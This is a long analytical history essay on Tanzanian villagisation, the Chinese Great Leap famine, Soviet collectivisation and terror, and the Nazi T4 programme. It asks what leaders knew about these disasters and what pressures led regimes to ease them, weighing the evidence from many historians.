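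The number of people in villages was meant to stand in for better services and farming, but officials soon worked towards the number itself. One administrator abandoned his plan to proceed selectively when he heard that another region had almost finished before his had begun. Officials counted a few truckloads of angry people left beside some surveyors' stakes as a village. In some places they made people take down a house and rebuild it about fifteen metres away to line it up with the others.

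*Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania* (Briggs, 1979) reports that officials in the Rufiji delta created villages without moving anyone, by drawing boundaries around existing homes.

It is hard to say how many people the Tanzanian government really moved. Nyerere claimed over 9 million, and *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard* (Askew 2008) puts the total for 1967–77 at about 10 million. Scott thinks it safer to say at least 5 million, because some villages existed only on paper and others already had inhabitants. The official village population grew by about 11 million between 1973 and 1976. If only 5 million people moved, about 6 million of that increase were people counted without having moved.

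### Why build villages beside roads?

Officials liked to put new villages along main roads, where they could reach and inspect them easily. When Nyerere visited the Shinyanga district in 1975, he found villages that were a single street of houses stretching for miles. The planners paid much less attention to soil and water. According to Scott, roughly 60 percent of the new villages were on dry land unsuitable for permanent farming. Some people had to leave riverside fields, which floods watered every year, for poor soil on higher ground.

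Large villages caused trouble even where the soil was good. Suppose a five-person household farms two hectares a year and uses each field only one year in six so that the soil can recover. It needs 12 hectares. If a village stood in the middle of its land, the farthest field would be about 1.7 kilometres away for a village of 360 people and 3.6 kilometres away for one of 1,700. Families could walk farther each day, or they could use the nearer fields more often and exhaust them. They also couldn't guard distant crops against animals, and crowding people and livestock together helped disease spread.

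Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2025), in *State Building in a Diverse Society*, note that resettled people usually moved no more than 8 kilometres. This weakens Scott's argument that resettlement destroyed local knowledge, since many farmers must have stayed in a climate they knew. But an 8-kilometre walk still made their old fields hard to farm.

Some districts suffered less than others. Farmers in Kilimanjaro and West Lake already lived close together and grew coffee and other cash crops that the government depended on for revenue, and many senior officials came from these areas. The government could therefore make exceptions where it risked losing revenue or where people had influence.

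### Was drought to blame for the food shortage?

Tanzania imported about five times as much food in 1975 as in 1973, and the cost rose about thirtyfold, so each ton cost about six times as much. The higher price per ton came from world prices and a weaker currency. Villagisation can explain only the need to import more food.

Several regions had severe droughts between 1974 and 1976. Mapolu cites the economist Andrew Coulson, who found that rainfall figures for the decade don't support drought as the explanation for the shortages. However, average rainfall over a decade can look normal even if two or three harvests failed. Comparing dry and wet districts would not easily separate the effects of drought from those of villagisation either. Officials used famine relief to make people move, so drought may have increased villagisation.

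Food imports were already high in 1973, before the national order, so something else must have started the problem. The worst shortage came during the main move, when families were building houses and clearing land instead of farming. *Politics and the Food Production Crisis in Tanzania* describes an apparent recovery in 1976–79, although it calls this an aberration and says the food crisis returned in 1980. The villages were in the same places during the recovery, so bad sites alone can't explain the shortage of 1974–75. The drought and the upheaval of the move probably caused much of it.

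Food shortages in the towns also didn't necessarily mean that farmers were growing less. State marketing boards paid them very little for their crops, and village shops had few goods to buy, so many families had good reason to grow food for themselves and sell less of it. Official figures would have missed much of this food. The figures are also confusing, since Mapolu says that output fell in many places after villagisation but also reports that food crop production grew by an average of 5 percent a year between 1972 and 1980.

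Nobody can say with much confidence how many tons of food were lost because of villagisation. Carlitz and colleagues point out that few studies of the economic damage have tried to separate cause from coincidence. One that did, a 2012 thesis by Philip Osafo-Kwaako, found better schooling and public services but lower consumption in areas that had gone through villagisation.

Tanzania's later decline had wider causes. Income per head fell from $180 in 1976 to $100 in 1991, although the fall was 15 percent after adjusting for purchasing power. Edwards (2012), in *Is Tanzania a Success Story?*, acknowledges that drought, higher oil prices and a war with Uganda in 1978–79 contributed. He argues that they did so much damage because years of socialist policy, including heavy taxation of farmers, had left the economy fragile.

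### Why did so few people die?

Tanzania probably differed most from the Soviet Union and China in that its government did not strip villages of their food. It wanted more crops to sell and fined families who planted too little, but it sent no brigades to search homes for grain. When the harvest was poor, farmers mostly sold less and could keep enough food to survive.

The government also spent 1.2 billion shillings on food imports, which Nyerere said would have bought a cow for every family in the country. China, by contrast, exported a record amount of grain in 1959. Tanzania could afford the imports partly because foreign governments gave it so much aid. By 1975 it received 75 percent more aid per person than the average for sub-Saharan Africa, according to Edwards. He thinks this aid did harm in the long run by keeping bad policies going, but it must have made the shortage much less deadly.

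Scott gives more weight to the state's weakness and to how peasants protected themselves. They left the new villages, smuggled crops, traded unofficially and neglected the communal fields to work their own plots. Local leaders often didn't want to fine their neighbours for this. Officials then divided many communal fields among households, and *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania* (1978) reports that serious efforts at collective farming had ended by 1975. Soviet and Chinese peasants tried many of the same tactics, but their governments punished them far more harshly.

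Ethiopia's military government sent officials to study Tanzania's villages and began its own national programme in 1985. Within about a year, it claimed to have put 4.6 million people into 4,500 villages with straight roads and numbered houses. It also sent many peasants to distant regions where their farming knowledge was useless, often separated them from their families, and forbade them to leave. Scott writes that the government's rural policy killed hundreds of thousands of people. Ethiopia was also suffering from drought and rebellion, which complicates the comparison with Tanzania. Still, the two governments had very similar village plans and very different death tolls, which suggests that the plans mattered less than how much force each government used and whether people could escape.

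### Did Scott only look at failures?

Scott chose most of his main cases because they had gone wrong. He also wrote a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's large programme of dams and regional development, but cut it to save space. A book about disasters can't show how often his four conditions lead to one. He claims only that a full disaster needs all four. A full disaster that lacked one of them would refute that claim, but a successful plan would not.

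Tanzania fits the theory only loosely. It had a single legal party, and it banned the Ruvuma association, one of the few rural organisations able to object. Yet Scott calls the state "relatively benign and weak", and the peasants frustrated much of the plan. The third and fourth conditions seem to be matters of degree, and Tanzania met both less fully than the Soviet Union did.

Whether villagisation failed also depends on which of its aims one considers. Carlitz and colleagues compared Tanzanians who were of primary-school age during the policy with people slightly older or younger, in more and less villagised districts. About two decades after the policy ended, people who had been schoolchildren in the more villagised districts identified more strongly with Tanzania than with their own ethnic group. People outside that age range differed little between districts, so the new political lessons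 in village schools probably mattered more than moving house. Nyerere wanted a united country and partly succeeded, but the same generation was also more willing to accept one-party rule.

Scott accepts that central planning is sometimes the best method, for example in space exploration, flood control, transport networks and epidemic control. He compares wheat, which needs little attention between sowing and harvest, with raspberries, which need careful pruning and picking and spoil within days. Soviet collective farms were reasonably good at growing grain, while families grew most of the fruit and vegetables on small private plots. This supports his argument that central plans fail where a task needs constant local judgement. But because grain was the crop that suited collective farms best, the loss of farmers' knowledge can't fully explain the Soviet famine.

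### Dictatorship, or planning itself?

*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that Scott's book should mainly have been a criticism of authoritarianism. Scott lists an authoritarian state as one of four conditions for planning disasters, which the review compares to listing an arsonist alongside dry weather, undergrowth and wind as causes of a wildfire.

Scott wrote that high modernism could encourage useful reform in parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with citizens, and that it became potentially lethal only when an authoritarian state took it up. But dictatorship alone doesn't explain why Nyerere's officials thought straight rows of houses would produce more food. British colonial officials had made similar mistakes in the same country. After the Second World War, they worked with a subsidiary of Unilever, the consumer-goods company, on a plan to clear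 3 million acres for peanuts. They allowed nine weeks to survey the land, much of it from the air. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of it and harvested fewer peanuts than they had sown, and they gave up.

A government that knows too little can also do harm. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010) points out that a state that can't see what is happening in society can't protect people from bandits or powerful local families. Scott agrees that local customs can be oppressive, and says he opposes plans that leave no room for local knowledge, not the state as such.

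### Do markets simplify too?

Scott's argument resembles that of the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners could never gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Hayek concluded that societies need market prices, which let people act on what they know without reporting it to a planner. In a review quoted in Econlib's *DeLong on Scott* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong places Scott's book at the end of the Austrian tradition's long fight against planning. Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010) also puts Scott in Hayek's tradition, although Scott rejected Hayek's policies.

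Scott answers that markets also simplify, because they reduce a thing's quality to its price. In an interview quoted in *Scott versus Hayek* (Farrell, 2010), he gives the example of Chicago's grain trade, in which merchants had to sort many varieties of grain into two or three grades before shipping them abroad. In *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, Farrell (2007) finds this side of the argument partly convincing but wishes Scott had developed it further. In *Markets and Metis*, Reamer (2024) also sees it as the main point on which Scott and Hayek disagree.

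The comparison is fair as far as lost knowledge goes. But Scott notes one difference: "for capitalists, simplification must pay". A grain merchant whose grades are useless loses customers, whereas Tanzanian officials could keep adding villages to their totals even if no one could farm there. The need to make a profit is a weaker protection when customers have nowhere else to go, or when a government covers the losses.

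## Did leaders not know, or not act on what they knew?

Scott blames failed plans largely on what officials cannot learn from a distance. A government that keeps taking grain from starving villages may not know they are starving, or it may know and care more about something else. Better feedback, meaning information about results that reaches people who can change the policy, would help in the first case but do little in the second. China is the hardest case to judge because local officials hid a great deal from leaders, but those leaders had also received many warnings.

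### What grain shipments suggest about Beijing's knowledge

No document records exactly what Mao knew in 1959. In a preliminary paper, Fan and colleagues tried to infer it from what each level of government did with its grain:

1. The central government decided how much grain left each province, whether for other provinces or for export.
2. From 1958, provincial governments decided how much of the remaining grain to sell back to villages that had run short, and Beijing could not easily see how much they sold.
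3. If Beijing knew where the famine was worst, it should have taken less grain from those provinces.
4. If provincial officials knew, they should have sold more grain back to the villages.

The researchers compared provinces in each year from 1954 to 1966. They measured the famine in four ways: the fall in the harvest, death rates, the number of people born each year who appeared in a later census, and the deaths of small children that women reported in a 1988 survey. The table uses the first measure and shows how grain movements changed for every 100 tons by which a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

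| Year | Grain sent out of the province (tons) | Grain sold back to villages (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

When floods ruined harvests in 1954 and 1956, Beijing took much less grain from the affected provinces. From 1958 to 1960, any such reduction was too small to distinguish from zero. But provincial governments were already selling more grain to villages where the harvest had failed. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine by 1959, but that Beijing was largely unaware of it until the end of 1960.

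Provincial officials could release grain because they ran the state's granaries from day to day. Li Xiannian, the vice premier in charge of economic planning, later said they often used the grain without telling Beijing. They could not release much, though, because an official who had reported a record harvest would have had trouble explaining an empty granary.

The evidence about provincial officials is convincing, but the conclusion about Beijing depends on the assumption that leaders who knew about the famine would have relieved it. The figures would look the same if they had known and done nothing. Fan and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the party depended on peasant support, that famines had helped bring down earlier dynasties, and that Mao did change course in 1961. These are good reasons to doubt that Mao would knowingly have accepted ten million deaths, but weaker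 reasons to think he would have given up the Great Leap Forward over a smaller famine that he expected to end soon.

The provinces that suffered most, as measured by deaths, even sent out more grain in 1959. We can infer little from this about what Beijing knew, because taking more grain from a province would itself have caused more deaths there.

### Why false reports went unchallenged

The government had closed private grain markets, so no rise in prices could reveal a shortage. Newspapers reported record harvests. Leaders toured the countryside, but local officials staged what they saw. The national statistics bureau had no local offices and relied on bureaus that local leaders controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever figures would please those leaders, but to keep the true ones in case Beijing asked for them.

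Senior leaders had a private source of news, a restricted bulletin called *Neibu Cankao* ("Internal Reference"). The state news agency published it twice a day, according to Michael Schoenhals. It was useful only if its reporters dared to write about hunger, and they could be branded as rightists like anyone else.

Some ordinary people wrote directly to Mao. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013) reviews a collection of party documents that includes six cases of local authorities intercepting letters to higher officials. One county leader in Guizhou told the police to hold back 100 letters, including one to Mao from a propaganda official describing mass starvation. The official was then publicly humiliated and sent to hard labour. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints.

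### Warnings that did reach the leadership

Other reports got through, some of them before the Great Leap Forward had properly begun:

- In April 1958 the Central Committee's General Office circulated telephone reports of severe food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui alone, 1.3 million people had no food supplies.
- In October 1958, Bernstein notes, Mao expressed real concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan.
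- Late that autumn Mao condemned officials for making peasants do exhausting work without enough food or rest. He recognised that fear of the "rightist" label was a major reason for it, according to Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006).
- Early in 1959 Peng Dehuai visited Hunan and Chen Yun visited Henan. Both concluded that the harvest figures were inflated, as *The Great Famine*, on Bevin Alexander's website, describes.
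- On 9 April 1959 the State Council, China's cabinet, sent up a table showing 25.17 million people without food in fifteen provinces.

Mao told the leaders of the fifteen provinces to deal with the problem promptly. But he called it a "temporary (two month) urgent crisis" and did not relax the policy that had caused it, according to The Concord Review's *Great Famine* (2025). Later that month, he received reassuring reports that Henan and Hebei had stopped the famine from spreading.

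The historian Frank Dikötter thinks the party usually knew it was starving people. He argues in *Key Arguments*, on his website, that the theory that the state took too much grain by mistake is largely a myth, and at most partly true for the autumn of 1958. He relies heavily on a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, at which Mao told officials to collect up to a third of the grain. Mao also said that, if food ran short, it was better for half the people to die "so that the other half can eat their fill".

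Bernstein takes this as exaggeration. Mao spoke just as casually about half the population dying in a nuclear war, and within weeks he was worrying about the 25 million people without food. Just before the remark, he had warned against distributing resources evenly, and some historians think he meant dropping half of China's planned industrial projects so that the rest could succeed. Exaggeration seems more likely than a plan for mass death. But the order to collect up to a third of the grain was real, and some subordinates may have taken the remark literally. Soon afterwards, a poster in Shandong claimed that Mao had ordered half the population to be left to starve.

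### What happened at Lushan?

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. According to Teiwes and Sun's *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959*, Mao at first seemed ready to make significant changes to the Great Leap Forward. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that he expected the meeting to correct the most radical policies.

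On 14 July Peng, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the campaign's excesses and the false harvest reports. The letter didn't mention famine. Mao replied in front of the meeting nine days later.

In *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, Mao (1959) accepted the main responsibility for the mistakes of 1958 and 1959. He admitted that his steel target had sent 90 million people to work on smelting and caused a "great catastrophe". But he described the shortages as "too few vegetables, too few hair-grips, no soap". He said the government would fall within a week if newspapers printed bad news every day. He also threatened to raise another army if the existing one would not follow him.

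Peng lost his post, and the party condemned him and his supporters as an anti-party clique. In September Mao ordered officials to distribute Peng's letter of submission to party organisations at every level (Mao (1959), in *Comment On P’eng Te-huai’s Letter Of 9 September*). Even the smallest branch would therefore learn what had happened to a famous marshal who had criticised the campaign.

Mao revived the Great Leap Forward and promoted a new campaign against "rightists" into the spring of 1960. The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists, and by May 1961 had acknowledged that 70 percent of these labels were wrong. In Shizhu, where villagers had walked to other counties to post letters, one commune leader announced that any official who did not join in beatings was a rightist.

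Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, conceded in January 1962 that much of Peng's letter was factually correct. *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone, 1990) translates the speech, which he gave to a conference of 7,000 officials. Liu still defended the purge, claiming that Peng had led a secret faction with foreign connections. Schoenhals and Stone cite research that casts doubt on both the faction and the foreign connections. Liu said that others who made the same criticisms had been entitled to make them, but a county official deciding whether to report hunger in 1959 could not have relied on the party to make that distinction.

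### How many deaths followed from Lushan?

In the "Dictators" chapter of *Stalin and Mao*, the historian Lucien Bianco estimates that two-thirds of the famine's victims could have been saved if Mao had not relaunched the campaign that summer. That would be about 10 to 30 million people, depending on the total death toll.

The timing makes a large figure plausible. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of the excess deaths came in 1960 and 1961. The state collected the 1959 autumn harvest after Lushan, so it could still have lowered the quotas. In the 1959–60 season it took 39.7 percent of the crop before selling some back, and Bernstein considers this procurement the main source of the famine at its height. But saving two-thirds of the victims would have meant preventing almost all the deaths of 1960 and 1961. The 1959 harvest was already poor, so Mao would have had to cut procurement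 sharply and send food to the villages, as well as cancel the new campaign.

The worst known local disaster began soon after the meeting. Between October 1959 and April 1960, about a million people died in the Xinyang district of Henan, where the local government took their food and forcibly stopped them from leaving (O'Neill, in *The politics of death*). Mao did not receive a report on the deaths until October 1960, and he was shocked by it. But Bernstein (2006) finds that Mao had already expressed concern about abnormal deaths that spring, without pressing officials hard enough to prevent them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing knew almost nothing until the end of 1960.

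### Did purges cause the false reports?

At Lushan, the party repeated on a larger scale what it had done in 1957–58, when its Anti-Rightist Campaign punished people who criticised grain policy. A 2025 study by He and Wu links that earlier purge to exaggerated harvest claims, excessive grain collection and famine deaths. The link to exaggeration is the weakest. An increase from 55 to 226 victims made a county about 2 percentage points more likely to announce a record yield in the *People's Daily* in a given year, and the result is only marginally significant. The data also omit many exaggerations because the newspaper's editors chose which claims to print.

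He and Wu also compared neighbouring counties that the Communists had happened to take at different times in the civil war of 1946–49. The Communists had already purged the areas they took early, so in 1957 they found more targets in the areas they had taken later. Near the old military border, counties on the side taken later had almost twice as many purge victims in 1957–58, and their death rates in 1960 were about 22 percent higher. These counties had kept more grain per person than their neighbours across the border before the purge, but kept less afterwards.

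This reversal suggests, but doesn't prove, that the purge changed how officials behaved. Officials in areas taken later may have had other reasons to show their loyalty. But counties with larger purges did not replace their party secretaries more often, so it is more likely that the surviving officials had become frightened than that harsher ones had taken over.

### Soviet leaders and the 1937 census

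Soviet leaders had less reason to be surprised by famine, because they had heard about starvation well before the worst deaths. In April 1933 the novelist Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about beatings and starvation in his district. Stalin sent grain there, but in his reply he accused the peasants of waging a "silent war". He evidently had accurate information and could act on it, but he regarded starving people as opponents.

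Accurate reports do little good if leaders treat the damage as proof of sabotage. Mao responded to the Xinyang report by writing, "Bad people took power, grain output fell and food was insufficient", according to the South China Morning Post's *Xinyang was not the only place*. Ieng Thirith likewise concluded that enemy agents were to blame for the hunger and illness she saw in Cambodia.

In January 1937 Soviet census takers counted about 162 million people, although Stalin had publicly claimed 168 million three years earlier. Famine deaths explained much of the gap. The government declared the census defective, kept the results secret and arrested its organisers, and the police shot several of them. In 1939 statisticians who knew what had happened to their predecessors conducted a new census and reported about 170 million people.

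The census came too late to help anyone who had starved in 1933. The Soviet central government had collected the bad news itself, then suppressed it and punished the people who had counted correctly. In China, by contrast, local officials hid bad news from Beijing.

### Which failures came from missing information?

The clearest case of ignorance is China's decision to sow less grain in 1959. It served neither industry nor exports, and it made sense only if the reported harvests were real. The same false reports help explain why Beijing set such high quotas after the 1958 harvest and why it exported so much grain at first. But Dikötter also describes Zhou Enlai, with Mao's backing, pressing the countryside for more grain to pay for foreign purchases, so the exports partly reflected the leaders' priorities.

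The decision to relaunch the Great Leap Forward after Lushan mainly reflected Mao's priorities rather than ignorance. By then he had heard about starvation in many provinces, knew that fear was making officials abuse peasants, and had admitted that the steel drive was a catastrophe. He probably did not expect ten million deaths in 1960, but he could easily have found out much more about the danger. After the Xinyang report, he sent colleagues to investigate the countryside and asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. He could have done the same in 1959, or asked the provincial statisticians for the true figures that Xue had told them to keep.

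Provincial leaders had better information, and their choices also mattered. In 1960 the death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui and 12.3 in Shaanxi. Differences in harvests and quotas explain some of this gap, but probably not all. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, uses county data to argue against placing responsibility squarely on Mao and the central leadership, but accepts that their zeal contributed significantly to the deaths.

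In the Soviet Union, overly optimistic harvest forecasts can explain the original grain plan for 1932, but not the searches, blacklists and closed borders of the following winter. By then the leaders knew peasants were starving, and they put grain deliveries and obedience first.

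## When did extreme campaigns slow down or stop?

Leaders who ignored warnings for months sometimes changed course within days. Soviet and Chinese leaders eased failing campaigns, and Hitler halted one killing programme after Germans protested. Most of these retreats were late, partial or temporary.

### Stalin's retreat in March 1930

The first slowdown came about three months after the Soviet government began forcing peasants into collective farms. Stalin (1930), in *Dizzy with Success*, boasted that half of all peasant farms belonged to collectives by 20 February, more than double what the Five-Year Plan had called for. But he accused local officials of getting carried away and using force, and told them membership had to be voluntary.

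In early 1930, Soviet peasants were rioting and slaughtering their animals, and the spring sowing was only weeks away. The police counted more than 13,000 disturbances in the countryside that year, almost half of them in March. After Stalin's article "Dizzy with Success" appeared in early March, so many peasants left the collective farms that the share of households in them fell from more than half at the start of the month to less than a quarter by late summer.

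Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, think Stalin wanted to blame others for the disorder and take the credit for ending it. Leaders soon resumed the campaign. The weather and the harvest were both unusually good in 1930, and Davies and Wheatcroft (2004) argue in *The Years of Hunger* that this success in a year of turmoil encouraged leaders to think they could easily overcome the problems in farming.

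### Secret cuts to the grain quotas in 1932

On 25 July 1932 Stalin proposed reducing Ukraine's grain quota. He told Lazar Kaganovich that he had waited because talk in June of a reduction would have demoralised the officials organising the collection. The Politburo approved the cut on 17 August and forbade its publication. Newspapers kept insisting that every region deliver its full quota.

Two more cuts followed, on 30 October and 12 January. Together the three cuts lowered the amount that Ukrainian peasants owed, not counting state farms, from 5.83 million tons to 3.77 million, about a third. But a lower quota leaves more food in a village only if officials could otherwise have collected it. Even after months of searching homes, they collected 3.53 million tons, less than the reduced quota. Much of the grain that the Politburo gave up probably did not exist, although the cuts may have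 let some villages stop delivering sooner.

The government reduced the quota in the North Caucasus, but it would not let local officials leave people more to eat. By early November, the Politburo had cut the quota to two-thirds of the original. Kaganovich then enforced the new figure with even more violence. By 9 December the police had arrested 13,803 people in the region, and 285 had been sentenced to death. One local party secretary, N. V. Kotov, had secretly given collective farmers about twice the permitted grain for their work. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison, but regional leaders demanded a retrial and had him executed.

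### Grain loans in 1933

In September 1932 the Politburo ruled out lending seed to farms. By the following February, the North Caucasus had collected only half the seed it needed, and sowing was due to start in March. The Politburo changed its mind and lent about 1.2 million tons of seed to several regions before the end of the sowing season. Farms had to repay the loans after the harvest, with 10 percent extra.

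It provided much less food. Between February and July, it and the government issued about 320,000 tons in 35 secret decisions. Only about a third was wheat, rye or flour, and most of the rest was grain normally fed to animals.

Local authorities gave most of the food to people who could work in the fields. On 31 March the Ukrainian party leadership told hospitals in the Kiev region to separate starving patients who were improving from those who were still sick, and to feed the improving patients much more so that they could return to work. But schools and nurseries received some grain for hungry children, whether or not their parents were working.

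The government could have done more. In the first half of 1933 it exported 223,000 tons of grain, enough to feed about 1.6 million people for those six months at the official requirement. Davies and Wheatcroft point out that the country was desperately short of foreign currency, that many townspeople were hungry too, and that grain reserves in July amounted to less than two months' supply. These are reasons for caution about how many people the reserves could have saved, but they don't explain why Stalin never asked for foreign aid. Such aid had saved many lives in the famine of 1921–22, but asking for it would have meant admitting that collectivisation had failed.

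The police also eased off that spring. In May, when Soviet prisons held about 800,000 people, Stalin and Molotov condemned the "saturnalia of arrests" and ordered officials to cut that number by half. The Politburo stopped regional police tribunals almost everywhere from passing death sentences, but in 1937 it gave this power to the new troikas.

### The end of the mass operations in November 1938

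Stalin ended the mass operations far more abruptly than he had relaxed the grain campaign. On 17 November 1938 his government issued a Politburo decree, *On Arrests, Supervision by the Procuracy and the Conduct of Investigations*, that abolished the troikas. Gregory writes in *Russia's Re-Stalinization* that Stalin blamed "local excesses" for a campaign that had killed an average of 1,400 people a day. According to official figures, death sentences in political cases fell from about 329,000 in 1938 to about 2,600 in 1939.

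It is harder to say why Stalin stopped then. *Stalin's Restoration of the "Socialist Legality" in Chechen-Ingushetia (1938-1940)* traces the start of the change to August, when Lavrenty Beria became Yezhov's deputy, and cites a view that foreign and domestic pressures forced Stalin to adjust his policy. The arrests were depriving the country of managers and army officers as war approached. Stalin may also have thought that the police had become too powerful, or that they had already removed most of the people he feared. Yezhov made a convenient scapegoat, and the government shot him in February 1940.

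Regional police chiefs had kept asking for higher execution limits, but they stopped when Moscow told them to. Stalin could still halt the killing, whatever momentum it had acquired, and he could presumably have done so earlier.

The mass operations did not resume, but Stalin still used mass executions. In March 1940 the Politburo ordered the police to shoot Polish officers and other prisoners. The police killed about 22,000 people, many of them in the forest at Katyn.

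### Hitler's halt to the gassing in August 1941

On 3 August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killing of disabled people in a sermon. He warned that a government that could kill "unproductive" people could one day kill anyone who became old or frail. Officials wanted to silence him but feared unrest among Catholics. According to German History in Documents and Images, the government left Galen alone, as Goebbels wanted.

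Hitler stopped the centrally organised gassing on 24 August, partly in response to the protests. Another reason may have been that the programme had by then reached roughly the 70,000 deaths its planners had originally set as their goal. About a hundred of its staff later helped run the death camps of Operation Reinhard.

Doctors and nurses also went on killing patients by giving them overdoses, starving them or leaving them untreated, as T4-Denkmal's *Decentralised »euthanasia«* describes. The killing of disabled children never stopped, and staff at the Hartheim gassing centre kept murdering concentration camp prisoners until December 1944. From August 1942 medical staff again killed adult patients on a larger scale, but hid it more carefully, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *"Euthanasia" Killings*. The museum's *German Bishop Condemns the Killing of People with Disabilities*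 gives a total of at least 250,000 deaths for 1939–45. Some of those victims died outside the gassing programme before the halt, so the difference between the two totals is not the number who died after the halt.

The protests probably saved some lives, but they protected only some of the regime's victims. The patients had relatives all over Germany, and many of these relatives belonged to churches that the government did not want to provoke during a war. The editors' introduction to Galen (1941), *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*, mentions a letter from September 1941 in which Galen endorsed Hitler's war against "Judeo-Bolshevism". By then, German forces were already massacring Jews in the occupied Soviet Union.

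### China's false start in 1959

Early in 1959, as reports of hunger reached Beijing, Mao told officials to stop seizing villagers' property without payment. In late April he wrote to officials down to the leaders of village production teams, telling them to ignore impossible targets and promise only what they could grow. The government lowered that year's steel target from 18 million tons to 13 million and returned small private plots to peasants.

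These changes gave villages more freedom but did not reduce the state's demand for grain, which peaked at almost 40 percent of that year's harvest. Mao revived the campaign after the meeting at Lushan.

Local relief could disappear quickly, as it did in Wuwei county, Anhui. Zhang Kaifan, one of the province's leaders, closed Wuwei's communal kitchens in July 1959 so that families could cook for themselves. Mao denounced him in August, and the party removed him. Zhang had accompanied Peng Dehuai on a visit to Anhui the previous December. *Grain, Local Politics, and the Making of Mao's Famine in Wuwei, 1958–1961* (Cao and Yang, 2015) suggests that his opponents may have used the visit to portray him as Peng's local agent.

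### The retreat of 1960–61

The larger change began on 3 November 1960, shortly after Mao received the report on mass deaths in Xinyang. An emergency directive required communes to return control of land and labour to smaller groups of villagers. It also allowed private plots again and reopened local markets. The state's share of the harvest fell from about 36 percent in 1960 to about 27 percent in 1961.

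China exported grain throughout the worst of the famine, but in 1961 it bought more than 5 million tons abroad, mostly from Canada and Australia. By 1963 the government had also sent about 20 million people from the towns back to the countryside, so villages had fewer townspeople to feed. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* dates the change of policy to 1961 and calls it far too late. Beijing had issued the directive for it a few months earlier, but by then officials were already collecting that autumn's crop.

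Anhui, which had the highest death rate in China under its leader, Zeng Xisheng, went further. In the spring of 1961, Zeng let households farm particular fields and keep part of anything they grew above an agreed amount. Most of the province's production teams had adopted this system by the end of the year. Mao had allowed Zeng to try it, but the party dismissed Zeng early in 1962, and Mao turned against household farming that summer. The recovery had begun by then, so the government needed the system less. Anhui's farmers revived household farming in the late 1970s, after Mao's death, and it then spread across China.

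### Did policy end the famine, or did the deaths?

About 245,000 people, a quarter of the population, died in Wuwei between 1958 and 1960. Cao and Yang conclude from the county's archives that the famine ended because so many people had died that the remaining population needed much less grain, not because of peasant resistance or more moderate policies.

The arithmetic makes this plausible for Wuwei. If a quarter of the people die and the amount of food stays the same, each survivor has a third more to eat, so a daily ration of 0.45 kilograms becomes 0.60. The real gain may have been smaller because fewer people were left to bring in the harvest. If the state took the extra grain, the survivors gained nothing.

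The same explanation does not work for China as a whole. Between 15 and 45 million deaths in a population of about 650 million would have given each survivor only about 2 to 7 percent more food. The state taking a smaller share of the crop, along with imports and private plots, must have mattered more in most places. Wuwei is still a reason not to assume that a famine ended because the government changed its policy, since deaths can fall after such a change because the people most at risk are already dead.

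### Cambodia's leaders never retreated

Pol Pot's government made no comparable change. In 1978, its last full year, it carried out some of its largest massacres in the East Zone, whose people it suspected of sympathy with Vietnam. It had also been raiding Vietnamese villages. Vietnam invaded in late December, mainly to protect its own border, and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. The invasion ended the rice collections and the ban on private food in most of the country.

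The Khmer Rouge might eventually have eased their campaign if they had stayed in power. They ruled for less than four years, whereas Mao had governed for eleven when he issued the emergency directive. But by 1978 they had seen three years of hunger and had responded mainly by purging officials.

### Which pressures worked?

The table gives the pressure that seems to have mattered most in each case. Several had more than one cause.

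| Change | Main pressure | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Collectivisation paused, 1930 | Public resistance | No |
| Soviet grain quotas cut, 1932–33 | Exhausted resources | Only for that harvest |
| Soviet seed and food loans, 1933 | Exhausted resources | Only until the next harvest |
| Soviet mass operations ended, 1938 | Possibly a threat to the regime | Mostly |
| Gassing of disabled people halted, 1941 | Public resistance | No |
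| Great Leap Forward relaxed, early 1959 | Exhausted resources | No |
| Great Leap Forward abandoned, 1960–61 | Exhausted resources | Mostly |
| Khmer Rouge overthrown, 1979 | Outside force | Yes |

Regimes most often retreated because they ran out of resources, but this limit protects the people affected very poorly. A government that takes food from villages to supply towns and exports runs short after the villagers do, so millions can die before it lacks anything it considers essential.

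Public resistance worked when it threatened something the leaders needed immediately, such as the spring sowing in 1930 or Catholic support for the war in 1941. But in 1932 Stalin punished peasants' resistance as sabotage. By then most peasants were in collectives and hunger had weakened them, so he may have considered them less dangerous than in 1930.

Rivals at the top did not force any of the changes in the table. At Lushan, criticism from a senior leader even helped end a retreat that Mao had already begun. The nearest example of a useful rivalry is in Soviet science, where Lysenko lost the government's protection only after Khrushchev's colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964.

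### Moderation or a change of tactics?

A leader who has become more moderate can be expected to keep the gentler policy after the emergency has passed. By that standard, Stalin's 1930 retreat was tactical, since he resumed forcing peasants into collectives after the harvest. Hitler's 1941 halt was also tactical, because it mainly replaced a visible method of killing with less visible ones.

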